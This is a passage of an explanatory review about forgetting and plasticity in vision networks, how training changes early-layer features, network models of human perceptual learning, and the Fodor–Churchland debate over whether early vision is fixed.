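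*Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) also presents theory and experiments on image datasets indicating that deeper layers forget more. It measures forgetting as the difference that remains between a layer's old and new activations after a linear transformation has matched them as closely as possible, so mixing or rescaling the units doesn't count as forgetting. The theory and experiments indicate that wider networks forget more slowly, whereas Ramasesh and colleagues found that width hardly affected the loss of accuracy after one change of task.

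### How a new task moves an old feature

To explain forgetting feature by feature, Masip and colleagues, in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, assume that a layer's activations for an image x are a weighted sum of feature vectors:

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

Here fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is present in the image, and the feature vector φᵢ gives the direction and strength with which the layer represents it. Two features overlap if their vectors are not at right angles. If a layer represents more features than it has units, some features must overlap.

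A feature's allocated capacity measures how much of the layer's space it has to itself:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i, so the capacity is 1 when φᵢ is at right angles to every other feature vector. Suppose a layer has two features, each with a vector of length 1. When the vectors are at right angles, each feature has a capacity of 1. If training rotates them until they are 45 degrees apart, each capacity falls to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. If one feature's vector then shrinks to half its length, which Masip and colleagues call fading, that feature's capacity falls to 0.33 and the other's rises to 0.89.

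Fading doesn't reduce capacity if the feature vectors are at right angles to each other, but it can still cause forgetting. If a feature vector shrinks to half its length and the readout stays the same, the readout's output is half what it should be. Masip and colleagues count this as readout misalignment, as they do the effect of a rotation.

The argument that later layers can't recover lost capacity is too strong for the two-feature example. If the feature vectors are (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), the readout (1, −1) extracts the first feature exactly and ignores the second, although it amplifies any noise. The argument works better for a layer with more features than dimensions, where no set of linear readouts can separate all the features exactly.

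To work out how a new task moves these vectors, Masip and colleagues analysed a simplified model with a single readout w, which predicts a number ŷ = w·a(x) for each image. If the correct value is y and the loss is ½(ŷ − y)², the average gradient-descent step for feature i is

Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼSᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

where η is the learning rate. The term γⱼ = w·φⱼ measures how strongly the readout relies on feature j. Sᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢfⱼ over the new images, so it is large when features i and j are often strongly active together. βᵢ, the average of y·fᵢ, measures how well feature i predicts the new label. Because ŷ is the sum of all the γⱼfⱼ, the whole bracket equals the average of (ŷ − y)fᵢ. In other words, a feature's vector moves in proportion to the average prediction error on the images that contain the feature, and it moves only along the direction of the readout.

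If the feature is absent from the new images, fᵢ is always zero, so Sᵢⱼ and βᵢ are zero and the vector receives no gradient. A fur detector could therefore survive a task about ships. Almost every photograph contains edges, so an edge detector's vector will usually stay the same only if the errors on images with the edge it detects average out to about zero.

The push is strongest when a new task uses a feature in the opposite way from the old task. Suppose a feature is present at strength 1 in half of the new images, and no other feature is active in those images. The labels are 1 and −1, and the readout still predicts 1 whenever the feature is present, as the old task required.

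| New label when the feature is present | βᵢ | Bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1, as before | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 or −1 equally often | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always −1 | −0.5 | 1 |

The example assumes that the new task starts with the old readout. If it starts with a fresh one, the equation has no term for the old task, so the size of the push depends only on the new task's errors.

The feature that receives the strongest push at first isn't necessarily the one that the network forgets most. Masip and colleagues simulated tasks that shared all their features and measured how much of its original performance the model lost on earlier tasks. The loss was 33 per cent when the new task used the features in the opposite way, 36 per cent when the features were unrelated to the new labels, and 21 per cent when both tasks used them in the same way. They suggest that unrelated features are forgotten most because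 training on the new task does nothing to maintain them. When both tasks used the features in the same way, a new readout recovered nearly all the lost performance, because the feature vectors had grown by about 44 per cent and the old readout no longer matched their strength.

With several readouts, the pushes add up, and a feature vector can avoid them only by staying at right angles to all the readouts. In the simulations, adding readouts increased forgetting. Early layers might have this problem, since many filters read each early feature. In InceptionV1, for example, 64 second-layer filters read the 64 units of the first layer, so there may be no direction at right angles to all the filters. But a readout pushes a feature only when there is an error to correct, and edge detectors that are useful for every task may cause few errors.

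### Weight decay and unused features

In the simplified model, weight decay shrinks an unused feature vector just as it shrinks an unused weight, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the decay strength. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.05, the fraction of its length left after 20,000 steps is

(1 − 0.001 × 0.05)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The feature's vector keeps its direction, but an unchanged readout now gives only 37 per cent of the original value. The feature also loses capacity if other features overlap with it and keep their strength.

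In a real network, weight decay acts on the weights of every layer, so the shrinking can compound with depth. If a signal passes through three layers whose weights have all shrunk to 37 per cent, with no normalisation between them, the first layer's output shrinks to 37 per cent and the third layer's to 0.37³, or about 5 per cent. Masip and colleagues similarly suggest that fading is more likely in deep networks, because a change in any one layer can weaken a feature, while keeping its direction requires all the layers to stay coordinated. Early features should fade least in this way, because they have the fewest layers before them and new tasks are more likely to keep using them.

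### Five tasks in a vision transformer

To apply these ideas to images, Masip and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each: dogs and trucks, cats and automobiles, horses and birds, frogs and deer, and airplanes and ships. The network had six blocks, 128 numbers in each patch vector, and a separate last layer for each task. They trained it for 100 epochs per task and repeated the experiment with four seeds. They trained crosscoders on the outputs of the first, fourth and sixth blocks at all five checkpoints.

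In the sixth block, the five most important features for each task generally grew stronger while the network was learning that task and faded during later ones, as accuracy on the earlier tasks fell. The directions of the vectors did not overlap much more than before. Training used no weight decay, so it can't have caused the fading.

Masip and colleagues also tested whether misaligned readouts could explain the forgetting. For each task, they built a new last layer from the current directions of the task's important features, weighting each feature by its original importance. This restored accuracy on the dogs and trucks but helped only slightly with the others. They concluded that fading was the main cause of forgetting in this experiment. When they repeated the training with one last layer shared by all ten classes, the features faded less and overlapped more, so the cause seems to depend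 on how the tasks are set up.

Masip and colleagues found that the features they tracked in the first and fourth blocks grew stronger and gained capacity as the network learned new tasks. They contrast this with earlier reports of stable early layers, but call the finding tentative because the experiment was small.

### Can early layers be stable and gain capacity?

The two results may be compatible, because CKA ignores a layer's overall scale. In one of Masip and colleagues' simulations, CKA stayed high even though the features had grown enough to disrupt the old readout.

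Overall scale can't be the full explanation, though, because allocated capacity doesn't depend on it either. If every vector in a layer doubles, the numerator and denominator of Cᵢ both grow by a factor of 16. To gain capacity, the important features must have grown relative to the features they overlap with, or come to overlap with them less. Such changes also affect CKA, but often only slightly. If a layer has 64 equally strong, uncorrelated features and five of them grow by a fifth, CKA falls only to 0.99. An early layer could therefore have looked stable in the 2020 experiments while some of its features gained capacity.

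The training data may also explain some of the difference. The transformer's first task had only about 10,000 photographs, all of dogs or trucks, and its early features may still have been developing when the task ended. Their apparent gain during later tasks could be the rest of that development. The networks that Ramasesh and colleagues used were convolutional and had seen 25,000 photographs from five classes before the second task. Starting from a network already trained on a large and varied collection, and calculating CKA and capacity on the same checkpoints, would separate these explanations.

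There are also reasons to doubt the capacity measurements. Masip and colleagues warn that crosscoders, like sparse autoencoders, are sensitive to the random seed and can split one feature into several. They trained a crosscoder for each of the four networks but did not test how much their conclusions depended on the crosscoder. The features in the shallower blocks were harder to interpret, and many of the important features elsewhere responded to backgrounds such as grass or asphalt. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that edge or curve detectors in particular grew stronger.

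### Hundreds of tasks

After many tasks, a network may also become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a small convolutional network to distinguish one pair of ImageNet classes after another. It reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did little better than a linear network, and with some learning rates it did worse. If early features have disappeared by then, such a network may be unable to relearn them.

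Dead units, which output zero for every image, are one obstacle to relearning. They receive no gradient, so ordinary training can't revive them directly. Changes in earlier layers might still reactivate a dead unit in a later layer by changing its inputs. A first-layer unit has no trainable layers before it, so only different images can reactivate it.

Pixel scaling partly determines whether different images can revive a dead first-layer unit. A unit with only negative weights and no positive bias can never become active if all pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting the average first makes dark pixels negative, so they can activate the unit. Dohare and colleagues used values from 0 to 1 in a long experiment with handwritten digits, and they note that dead first-layer units stayed dead permanently. After 800 tasks, up to 25 per cent of the network's units had died at a learning rate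 of 0.01. With Adam, the figure levelled off at around 60 per cent.

Those percentages cover the whole network, so they don't show how many first-layer units died. The network was fully connected, and each task shuffled the pixels in a new way, which would make any edge detector useless. The experiment shows that first-layer units can die permanently, but it is poor evidence about what happens to edge detectors in a network that keeps seeing photographs.

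Studies of agents that learn to act from images suggest that the worst problems often occur after the image-processing layers. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the loss of plasticity mainly to the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future rewards, rather than the visual encoder. Norton's *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) cites earlier work that found a large share of nearly inactive units in the layer just after the encoder. His own experiments suggest that units in that layer are more likely to die when their inputs are far from zero relative to how much those inputs vary. In agents playing the video game Pong, only 3 to 6 of the layer's 64 units stayed alive, compared with 59 to 63 when he subtracted the average screen from every image.

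The number of dead units is also an unreliable measure of what a network can learn. One of Norton's agents reached expert play at Pong with only three live units in that layer, though it took a long time to train. Dohare and colleagues found that inactive units became more common as a network learned CIFAR-100 five classes at a time, whereas *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports that dead units became less common in a similar experiment. This decline was partly because the test set grew with each new group of classes, so each unit had more chances to respond to something. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) describes networks that lost plasticity without any dead units.

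Units can also become redundant while remaining active. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) reports that dead or duplicate units became more common as training accuracy fell, in several architectures including convolutional networks and vision transformers. If a detector for vertical edges became a copy of one for horizontal edges, the original detector would be lost, but the number of dead units would not change.

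Whether a network can relearn early features probably depends on how it trains. Achille and colleagues found that blurred images early in training could do lasting damage, but *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that restarting the learning rate after the blurred period almost closes the gap with a network trained only on clean images. This suggests that larger steps can reverse some of the damage, although a falling learning rate can't be the only cause of that damage. The accuracy results can't show which features the network relearned.

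Loss of plasticity is not inevitable. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that it was less of a problem when the data changed gradually. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss*, networks with layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations for each image, kept their plasticity under natural changes in the images and did better on new tasks than networks restarted from random weights. Dohare and colleagues found that a different kind of normalisation made the problem worse on the shuffled digits, so the benefit may depend on the method or on whether the images still share useful features.

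To keep networks able to learn, Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation, which occasionally replaces the least useful units in each layer. It measures usefulness as the size of a unit's activation times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps. Each new unit gets random incoming weights, but its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb the network at first. The method maintained plasticity in the experiments with ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

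However, this ability to learn new features may mean losing old ones. An edge detector that many later units use should score highly and survive, but a colour detector may score low during a long series of grey images and be among the first units replaced. At the replacement rate that Dohare and colleagues used for CIFAR-100, 0.00001 per unit per step, a layer of 64 filters would lose about 13 in 20,000 steps. Weight decay alone would shrink an unused colour detector's weights but preserve their direction, whereas replacement removes the detector completely.

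## What do networks that model human perceptual learning show about early layers?

Perceptual learning is a lasting improvement, gained through practice, in visual judgements such as telling whether one striped patch is tilted clockwise from another. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether it changes the first stages of the visual system or only how later stages use their signals. Some researchers now study this question by fine-tuning networks on the same tasks. Wenliang and Seitz (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Modeling Visual Perceptual Learning*, found that a network's early layers changed more when it had to judge finer differences. Volk, Pack and Bakhtiari (2026), in *The curriculum effect in visual learning*, connected every layer of a similar network directly to its output and found that this version behaved the same whether or not they froze the original layers.

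### Why practice seemed to change early visual cortex

Early studies found that the improvement was often specific to the practised stimulus. *Dissociable components of visual perceptual learning characterized by non-invasive brain stimulation* lists specificity to retinal location, orientation, spatial frequency (how closely spaced the stripes are) and eye. Someone who practises with nearly vertical stripes may improve little on nearly horizontal ones.

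He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in perceptual learning*, note that researchers historically took this specificity to location and orientation as strong evidence for change in early visual cortex. Neurons in V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, respond to a small part of the visual field and a limited range of orientations. If practice changed only the neurons that responded to the practised patch, it wouldn't help with patches elsewhere or at other angles.

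Later areas could instead learn to rely more on the V1 neurons that best distinguish the practised orientations. The learning would be just as specific, but V1 would stay the same. Researchers call the two accounts representation change and reweighting, and *Occipital and parietal non-invasive brain stimulation enhances perceptual learning and transfer* calls the choice between them a central debate in the field. In a network, the equivalents are a change in an early layer's features and a change in the readout. Specificity also depends on the training, since some later experiments found that learning transferred to new orientations, locations and even tasks.

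Recordings from monkeys haven't settled how much perceptual learning changes early visual areas. Wenliang and Seitz describe two studies in which monkeys learned to judge the tilt of Gabor patches, which are striped patches with blurred edges. Schoups and colleagues (2001) found that some V1 neurons, those that preferred orientations 12 to 20 degrees from the trained one, became more sensitive to small tilts around the trained orientation. Ghose and colleagues (2002) found very little change in V1 or the next area, V2, apart from a drop in the number of V1 neurons that preferred the trained orientation.

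It makes sense that the change was in neurons tuned to one side of the patch's orientation. Suppose a neuron's response follows a bell curve around its preferred orientation, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. The curve is flat at the top, so rotating a patch by half a degree from the preferred orientation lowers the response by only 0.03 per cent. If the patch starts 20 degrees away, the same rotation changes the response by 1.5 per cent of its maximum, which random variation in the neuron's firing could still easily hide. A 10-degree rotation from there changes the response by about 28 per cent of its maximum.

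More recent recordings also conflict. According to Neuroscience News' *Spot the Difference*, Schumacher and colleagues found altered tuning in the task-relevant V1 neurons of tree shrews that had learned fine orientation judgements. *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback* reports recordings from V4, a later visual area, where learning changed only the late part of the neurons' response and left the early part, driven by signals travelling up from the eyes, stable.

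### A network that practises judging tilt

Wenliang and Seitz took the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on object recognition and added a single readout unit. The network processes a reference patch and a target patch separately, with the same weights, and reduces them to two numbers, hᵣ and hₜ. The probability that it answers "clockwise" is

p = e^(hₜ − hᵣ) / (e^(hₜ − hᵣ) + 1)

If the two numbers are equal, p is 0.5. If hₜ is larger by 2, p is 0.88.

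The target differed from the reference by 0.5, 1, 2, 5 or 10 degrees. Wenliang and Seitz combined these five levels of precision with 12 reference orientations and various stripe widths, contrasts and amounts of noise, for 2,880 conditions. For each condition, they started from the same AlexNet weights and trained every layer for 1,000 steps with 20 pairs per step, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.0001. The readout weights started at zero, so the first step changed only the readout.

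They measured the change in a layer as

Σ|Δwᵢ| / Σ|wᵢ|

where wᵢ is a weight before training and Δwᵢ is the change in it. Finer tasks changed all five layers more. On logarithmic scales the fitted slope was −1, so halving the angle roughly doubled the change. The increase was proportionally larger in the lower layers than in the higher ones, except for layer 5. The changes were still small in absolute terms. The regression coefficients suggest that going from the coarsest to the finest task added something like one percentage point to the change in the early layers.

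Part of this effect may have arisen because the network learned coarse tasks quickly, and once it made few errors there was little gradient left to change any layer. On fine tasks it kept making errors, so the changes had longer to build up. That could explain why all layers changed more, but it doesn't obviously explain why the change grew by a larger factor in the lower ones. Differences in the images can't explain this, because Wenliang and Seitz used the same kinds of patches at every precision.

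It is less certain which layer changed most, because the result varied between layers 1 and 3 depending on the formula used to measure change. The effect of precision remained. In the two finest tasks, the higher layers reached their fastest rate of change earlier than the lower ones, which agrees with the reverse hierarchy theory of perceptual learning, which predicts that higher visual areas change first. Across all tasks, however, differences between layers explained only about 0.3 per cent of the variation in timing.

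### Changed weights in the first layer, but no new information

A large change in weights need not make a layer better at representing orientation. To test this, Wenliang and Seitz calculated the linear Fisher information per unit:

FI = (1/n) f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′

Here n is the number of units, f′ lists each unit's slope (how fast its average response changes as the patch rotates), and Σ is the covariance of the units' responses to repeated noisy versions of the same patch. This FI measures information about the stimulus, whereas Achille and colleagues used Fisher information to measure how much a network's predictions depend on its weights. If the noise in different units is independent, FI is the average of each unit's squared slope divided by its variance, so doubling every slope quadruples FI and halving every variance doubles it.

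The information rose most in the highest layers, where it rose at every level of task precision. In the lower layers, it rose significantly only for the most precise tasks. It did not visibly rise in the first layer, even though that layer's weights changed a lot.

Freezing layers gave a similar result. Wenliang and Seitz trained the network again with one or more of the lowest layers frozen, and measured its accuracy at the step where the fully trainable network had reached 95 per cent. Freezing only the first layer made little difference to the tilt task, but freezing the first two lowered accuracy considerably. In a second task, the network judged which of two faces looked more masculine. Accuracy fell significantly only when at least the first four layers were frozen, and layers 4 and 5 accounted for a larger share of the total weight change than in the tilt task. The more complex task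 therefore relied more on changes in higher layers.

This comparison partly measures how fast the network learns, because training stops at a fixed step. Wenliang and Seitz say that the network could do very well with only the readout trainable, and that the low learning rate they needed for stable training on the fine tasks caused more change in the lower layers. So the tilt task changed early layers under these training conditions, but did not strictly require that change.

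### Transfer and the comparison with monkeys

After training, Wenliang and Seitz tested the network on references rotated by 45 or 90 degrees and on stripes twice or half as wide. Transfer was poorest at 90 degrees. When the test was as fine as the training, finer training transferred less well, as it does in people. Much of this came from the difficulty of the test. When they tested every network at every precision, the precision of the test affected transfer more than the precision of the training, and networks trained on fine differences did better on coarse ones than networks trained on coarse differences did on fine ones.

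Learning in networks trained on coarse differences was also partly specific to the trained orientation, even though their lower layers showed no orientation-specific changes. This weakens the original argument that this learning changes V1, because learning can fail to transfer to other orientations without orientation-specific changes in the lower layers.

Wenliang and Seitz then asked whether precision could explain the disagreement between the monkey studies. They also considered two V4 studies, Raiguel and colleagues (2006) and Yang and Maunsell (2004).

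| Recordings | Area | Smallest tilt the monkeys could judge | Main change in the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoups and colleagues | V1 | 0.5–1.2° | Steeper response around the trained orientation |
| Ghose and colleagues | V1 and V2 | 3.3–7.3° | Very little |
| Raiguel and colleagues | V4 | 1.9–3.0° | Steeper, sharper and less variable responses |
| Yang and Maunsell | V4 | 1.9–5.4° | Stronger and narrower responses |

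The network's second layer was compared with V1 and V2, and its fifth layer with V4. After training on orientation differences of 1 degree, second-layer units tuned about 20 degrees from the trained orientation had steeper tuning curves at that orientation, similar to what Schoups and colleagues found. Training on 5-degree differences did not steepen the curves, consistent with the lack of change reported by Ghose and colleagues. The fifth layer showed most of the changes seen in V4 after both kinds of training, but its units became more sharply tuned only after training on 1-degree differences.

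The match is impressive for a network not designed for this purpose, but it is mostly qualitative. The second layer did not reproduce the drop in V1 neurons preferring the trained orientation, and the fifth-layer units were more narrowly tuned than real V4 neurons even before training. The monkey experiments also differed in more than precision. For example, Ghose and colleagues varied the stripe width during training, and Schoups and colleagues never showed the monkeys a reference patch.

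### Newer models

In *A neural geometry approach comprehensively explains apparently conflicting models of visual perceptual learning*, Cheng, Sanayei and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network, again with AlexNet's first five layers, to judge tilt under many levels of noise and contrast. Information about the tilt rose significantly only in layers 3 to 5. The statistical test used only four reference orientations, so it could easily have missed a smaller gain in layers 1 and 2.

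The early layers' responses did change. Tuning became modestly sharper in layers 1 to 4, and responses to the same stimulus varied less from trial to trial in all five layers. Cheng and colleagues found that the two tilts became easier to tell apart mainly because of this drop in variability. The average responses to the two tilts did not move significantly farther apart in any layer.

They also found that the direction of the difference between those two average responses rotated by roughly 50 to 70 degrees in every layer during training. If the difference kept its size, a readout still aligned with the old direction would pick up only 34 to 64 per cent of it. Some of the rotation could be noise, since the difference between responses to two nearly identical patches is hard to estimate. But if even half of the rotation is real, a layer can keep about the same amount of information about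 tilt and still need a new readout.

Cheng and colleagues looked for the same pattern in brains. After 22 people practised judging the direction of moving dots for ten days, their brain scans contained more information about direction in V3A and hMT+, two motion-processing areas beyond V1. Responses in these areas varied less but did not move farther apart. Recordings from V4 in two monkeys learning to judge contrast gave similar results. These findings support the mechanism the team proposes, but they don't support a change in the earliest visual areas.

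Volk and colleagues make the stronger case for reweighting. They also started from AlexNet, but they connected every layer directly to the output, so a useful signal in an early layer did not have to pass through the later ones. During training, the total size of these readout weights changed about 200 times as much as that of the convolutional weights, although filters can change their pattern while keeping the same total size. More convincingly, the network showed the same learning and the same failure to transfer when all the convolutional weights were frozen.

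Volk and colleagues traced the failure to transfer to which units the readout relied on, mainly a group of about 150. They recorded these units' responses to 100 natural images and estimated how many independent dimensions the responses had. The fewer the dimensions, the better the network transferred to stripes of a different width (r = −0.69). Networks that practised 5-degree differences before 1-degree ones had fewer dimensions and transferred better than those that practised only 1-degree differences. People who started with the easier task also transferred better.

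Volk and colleagues then trained a new network on the hard task alone but let it read only from the 150 most influential units of another network. That other network was trained on a mixture of easy and hard examples, with six easy ones for every hard one during the first 25 steps. The restricted network transferred significantly better than one trained on the hard task without this restriction. The choice of readout can therefore make learning more or less specific even when early features do not change.

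### Joining edges into a contour

Other visual tasks depend more on how edges fit together than on the exact tilt of each one. In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) tested AlexNet on images of 256 small Gabor patches. In half the images, 12 of the patches lined up to form a path, and in the other half those 12 pointed in random directions. A linear readout from the ImageNet-trained network detected the path with at most 68 per cent accuracy. Fine-tuning the network along with the readout raised accuracy to 94.3 per cent.

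Fine-tuning updated all the layers below the readout, including the first. Accuracy was only 59.6 per cent with the readout attached to the second convolutional layer, compared with 91.5 per cent at the end of the convolutional layers. Even after training for the task, the early layers couldn't detect the contour by themselves.

A likely reason is their small receptive fields. Doshi and colleagues built versions of AlexNet whose fifth-layer units saw only 11 to 33 pixels, compared with 195 in the ordinary network. Neighbouring patches on the path were about 32 pixels apart. After fine-tuning, a readout from the fifth layer scored between 52 and 71 per cent in the restricted networks and 89 per cent in AlexNet. The restricted networks were also somewhat worse at recognising objects, but that didn't explain the gap, because an AlexNet stopped halfway through its ImageNet training did as well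 on contours as the fully trained one. Giving the restricted networks a view of the whole image in their last layers narrowed the gap but did not close it. Networks whose receptive fields grew gradually from layer to layer did best.

The early filters probably did not have to change much, because an ImageNet-trained first layer can already detect the individual patches, which are ordinary striped edges. The difficult part is joining them up. This is a guess, because Doshi and colleagues did not compare the early filters before and after fine-tuning, or freeze only the early layers. The network did poorly when all of it was frozen, but that shows only that some layer had to change.

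Their second task required finer detail: judging whether the lower of two vertical lines was shifted left or right, with other shapes around them. With its convolutional layers frozen, VGG19 could do this only for isolated lines. After fine-tuning, some copies could also do it among other shapes, and like people they did better when there were more of those shapes, though only about two of eight training runs showed this clearly. AlexNet never learned to do it among other shapes, even when trained on that directly. Doshi and colleagues suggest that its first-layer filters are too large and too widely spaced to separate the lines from a nearby shape. If so, training wouldn't be enough, because it changes the filters' weights but not their size or spacing.

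### What fine judgements add, and how far the comparison with brains goes

Rotating a beagle by half a degree doesn't change its label, so a network that recognises objects can usually ignore such small differences. In the tilt task, the correct answer depends entirely on them. The signal is then weak in every layer, and improving it in the early layers can help all the layers above. Corrupted images change early layers for a different reason, which is that the pixels themselves have changed. In the tilt task, how much early layers change also seems to depend on the architecture. They changed most when their signals could reach the output only through the rest of the network. Volk and colleagues' network had a more direct route, and its early layers did not need to change.

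That makes it risky to infer from any one of these networks where learning happens in the brain. Wenliang and Seitz compared V1 with their network's second layer because earlier work had found that layers 2 and 3, but not layer 1, resembled human areas V1 to V3. Their match with V1 recordings is therefore not evidence about first-layer filters. They also trained the network on one task at a time, while a monkey also uses its V1 for everything else it sees. They suggest training on several tasks at once, which might limit how much early features change.

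Convolutional networks are also poorly suited to studying specificity to location, one of the original reasons for suspecting that perceptual learning changes V1. A convolutional layer applies the same filters across the whole image, so it can't improve a filter in one corner only. Partly for this reason, Volk and colleagues tested people with patches in new positions but tested their networks with stripes of a different width.

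These networks also lack feedback from later layers to earlier ones while they process an image. In the V4 recordings of *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback*, learning changed only the late part of the response, and the study attributes this change to feedback. *Recurrent inhibition refines mental templates to optimize perceptual decisions* reports that training changed the representation of orientation in the superficial layers of people's V1, but not in the middle or deeper layers. Signals from the eyes arrive mainly in the middle layers, so this change may also come from connections within the cortex rather than from new filters for the incoming image. A purely feedforward network can reproduce the improvement in performance only by changing its filters or its readout.

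## Does the claim that early vision is fixed apply to trained networks?

Philosophers and psychologists have long argued about whether people's beliefs can change what they see. On one influential view, the first stages of human vision work the same way whatever the viewer knows or wants. This view concerns what can influence vision while someone is looking at something. A network's edge detectors show a different kind of stability when they come through fine-tuning almost unchanged, because fine-tuning is a form of learning. Even the best-known defender of fixed perception accepted that learning could change it.

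### Why an illusion survives knowing better

The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of equal length, one ending in ordinary arrowheads and the other in fins that open outwards. The line with the open fins looks longer, even to someone who has measured both.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this illusion his main example in *Observation Reconsidered* (1984), where he tried to show that scientists with rival theories can still see the same thing when they look at the same experiment. His opponents had a good argument that what people see depends on what they already believe. The image on the retina fits many possible scenes, so the visual system has to infer the most likely one, and inference needs background knowledge.

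Fodor accepted that perception is a kind of inference. In the textbook explanation of the illusion that he cites, the visual system treats the fins as the corners of walls or boxes, infers that one line is farther away, and makes that line look longer to compensate. But he denied that this inference can draw on everything a person knows. Someone who has measured the lines knows that they are equal and that the drawing is flat. If the visual system could use either fact, the illusion should disappear.

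Fodor therefore proposed that perception makes inferences from a small stock of assumptions, without access to the person's other beliefs. He compared it to a mechanism that works out the structure of spoken sentences using only the incoming sound and a stored grammar. People who know the illusion aren't fooled about the lengths, however, because they can use everything they know, including the measurement, when forming a belief.

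Fodor called a system of this kind a module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine marks he gave. A module deals with a restricted subject matter, runs whether or not the person wants it to, and works fast. The rest of the mind can't access its intermediate steps. It is encapsulated, meaning that it can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind while processing an input. Its outputs are shallow, meaning fairly general and easy to compute. It has a fixed neural architecture, breaks down in characteristic ways, and develops at a characteristic pace and in a characteristic order. A system counts as a module if it has most of these marks to an appreciable degree, but encapsulation is more or less essential.

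The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended a narrower claim, that beliefs and goals can't directly influence a part of vision, which he called cognitive impenetrability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is a weaker condition than encapsulation. For example, a system for hearing speech might use the sight of the speaker's lips but not the listener's beliefs. That system would be impenetrable but not encapsulated from vision.

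Pylyshyn applied the claim to what he called early vision, the stage that works out the shapes and layout of visible surfaces before the person recognises any objects. Beliefs can still direct attention before this stage and affect how the person identifies things after it. Early vision does far more than detect edges and curves, so its counterpart in a network would extend well past the first few layers.

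### Upside-down lenses

Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, replied that Fodor had ruled out a view nobody held, that adopting a theory instantly changes how the world looks. Churchland argued that the question was whether vision could change at all, including through long practice. He also used the Müller-Lyer illusion against Fodor. If the visual system has learned to treat the fins as corners, then the illusion is a product of training, and someone trained in very different surroundings might not have it.

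Churchland's most striking evidence came from people who wore lenses that turned everything upside down. Knowing what the lenses did didn't help at first. After about a week of moving around and handling things, the wearers had adjusted, and the world reportedly no longer looked inverted. When they took the lenses off, they were briefly disoriented again. Churchland also pointed to the brain's wiring. More nerve fibres run from the visual cortex back to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station between the eye and the cortex, than run forwards, which suggests that early vision is not sealed off from later stages.

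Fodor (1988), in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, answered that whether perception changes over time is a separate question from whether beliefs change it at the moment of seeing. He had called these diachronic and synchronic penetrability in the earlier paper, where he granted that some diachronic change must happen. For example, children in China mostly grow up speaking Chinese, so their perception of speech must depend on what they hear. He doubted only that just any learning could change how things look.

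Fodor argued that the lenses were a special case. A growing body has to keep readjusting the link between sight and movement, and people adapt much less to such lenses if someone wheels them around than if they move themselves. He said Churchland needed an example of vision changing without such a practical reason, for instance because someone had studied physics. He also said that nobody knew what the backward-running fibres did.

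They also disagreed about ambiguous figures such as the Necker cube, a line drawing whose front and back faces seem to swap. People can flip it at will, and Churchland took this as a sign that higher-level assumptions control what they see. Fodor thought people flip it by looking at a different point of the drawing. Similarly, someone can raise their heart rate by exercising, but that doesn't put the heart under the control of their beliefs.

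Fodor and Churchland ended up closer on the facts than their tone suggests. Fodor conceded that nobody knew how much perception changes over time, and said he needed only enough stability for people with different histories to agree on what they observe. Both also thought that much learning happens after early visual processing. Churchland argued that even if early processing were completely rigid, people could connect its outputs to new concepts, as musicians do when they learn to recognise a middle C. Fodor described reading as educated inference from shapes that the eye could already detect. The equivalent in a network is a new readout on old features, which is how Volk and colleagues explained learning in their model of orientation practice.

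### Does the illusion depend on where people grow up?

Churchland had only speculated that different surroundings might remove the Müller-Lyer illusion. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*, argued that evidence for this had existed since 1966, when Marshall Segall's team published tests of 17 groups around the world. The team measured how much longer the line with ordinary arrowheads had to be for people to judge the two lines equal.

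In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line had to be about 19 per cent longer than the other before adults in Evanston, Illinois, saw the two as equal. For San hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari Desert, the figure was about 1 per cent. Children's results correlated with those of adults from the same group (r = 0.81), ranging from over 20 per cent in Evanston to zero among the Suku of the Congo. American data suggest that susceptibility changes little between 20 and old age. In South Africa, far more men than women left home to work in cities and mines, yet men and women were about equally susceptible.

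McCauley and Henrich concluded that visual experience in the first 20 years of life, and mostly before age 11, shapes the visual system's assumptions. One popular explanation is that children who grow up among square rooms and furniture learn to read certain angles as corners. Such an effect of experience would count against Fodor's belief that experience merely triggers an inborn system.

It would not show that vision lacks encapsulation. McCauley and Henrich point out that none of these people lost the illusion by learning about it, and that the data don't show adult vision changing either. The visual system could resemble the language system, which develops differently in Norway and Japan and then largely settles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a system a diachronic module.

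The cross-cultural evidence now looks much weaker. In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) went back to the original reports and found that Segall's team had excluded people who chose the illusory answer every time, along with others whose answers looked confused or biased. In some groups, this removed more than half the participants. Without the exclusions, the Zulu would have scored closer to the Western groups. One experimenter also admitted to an impulse to make people reconsider unexpected answers.

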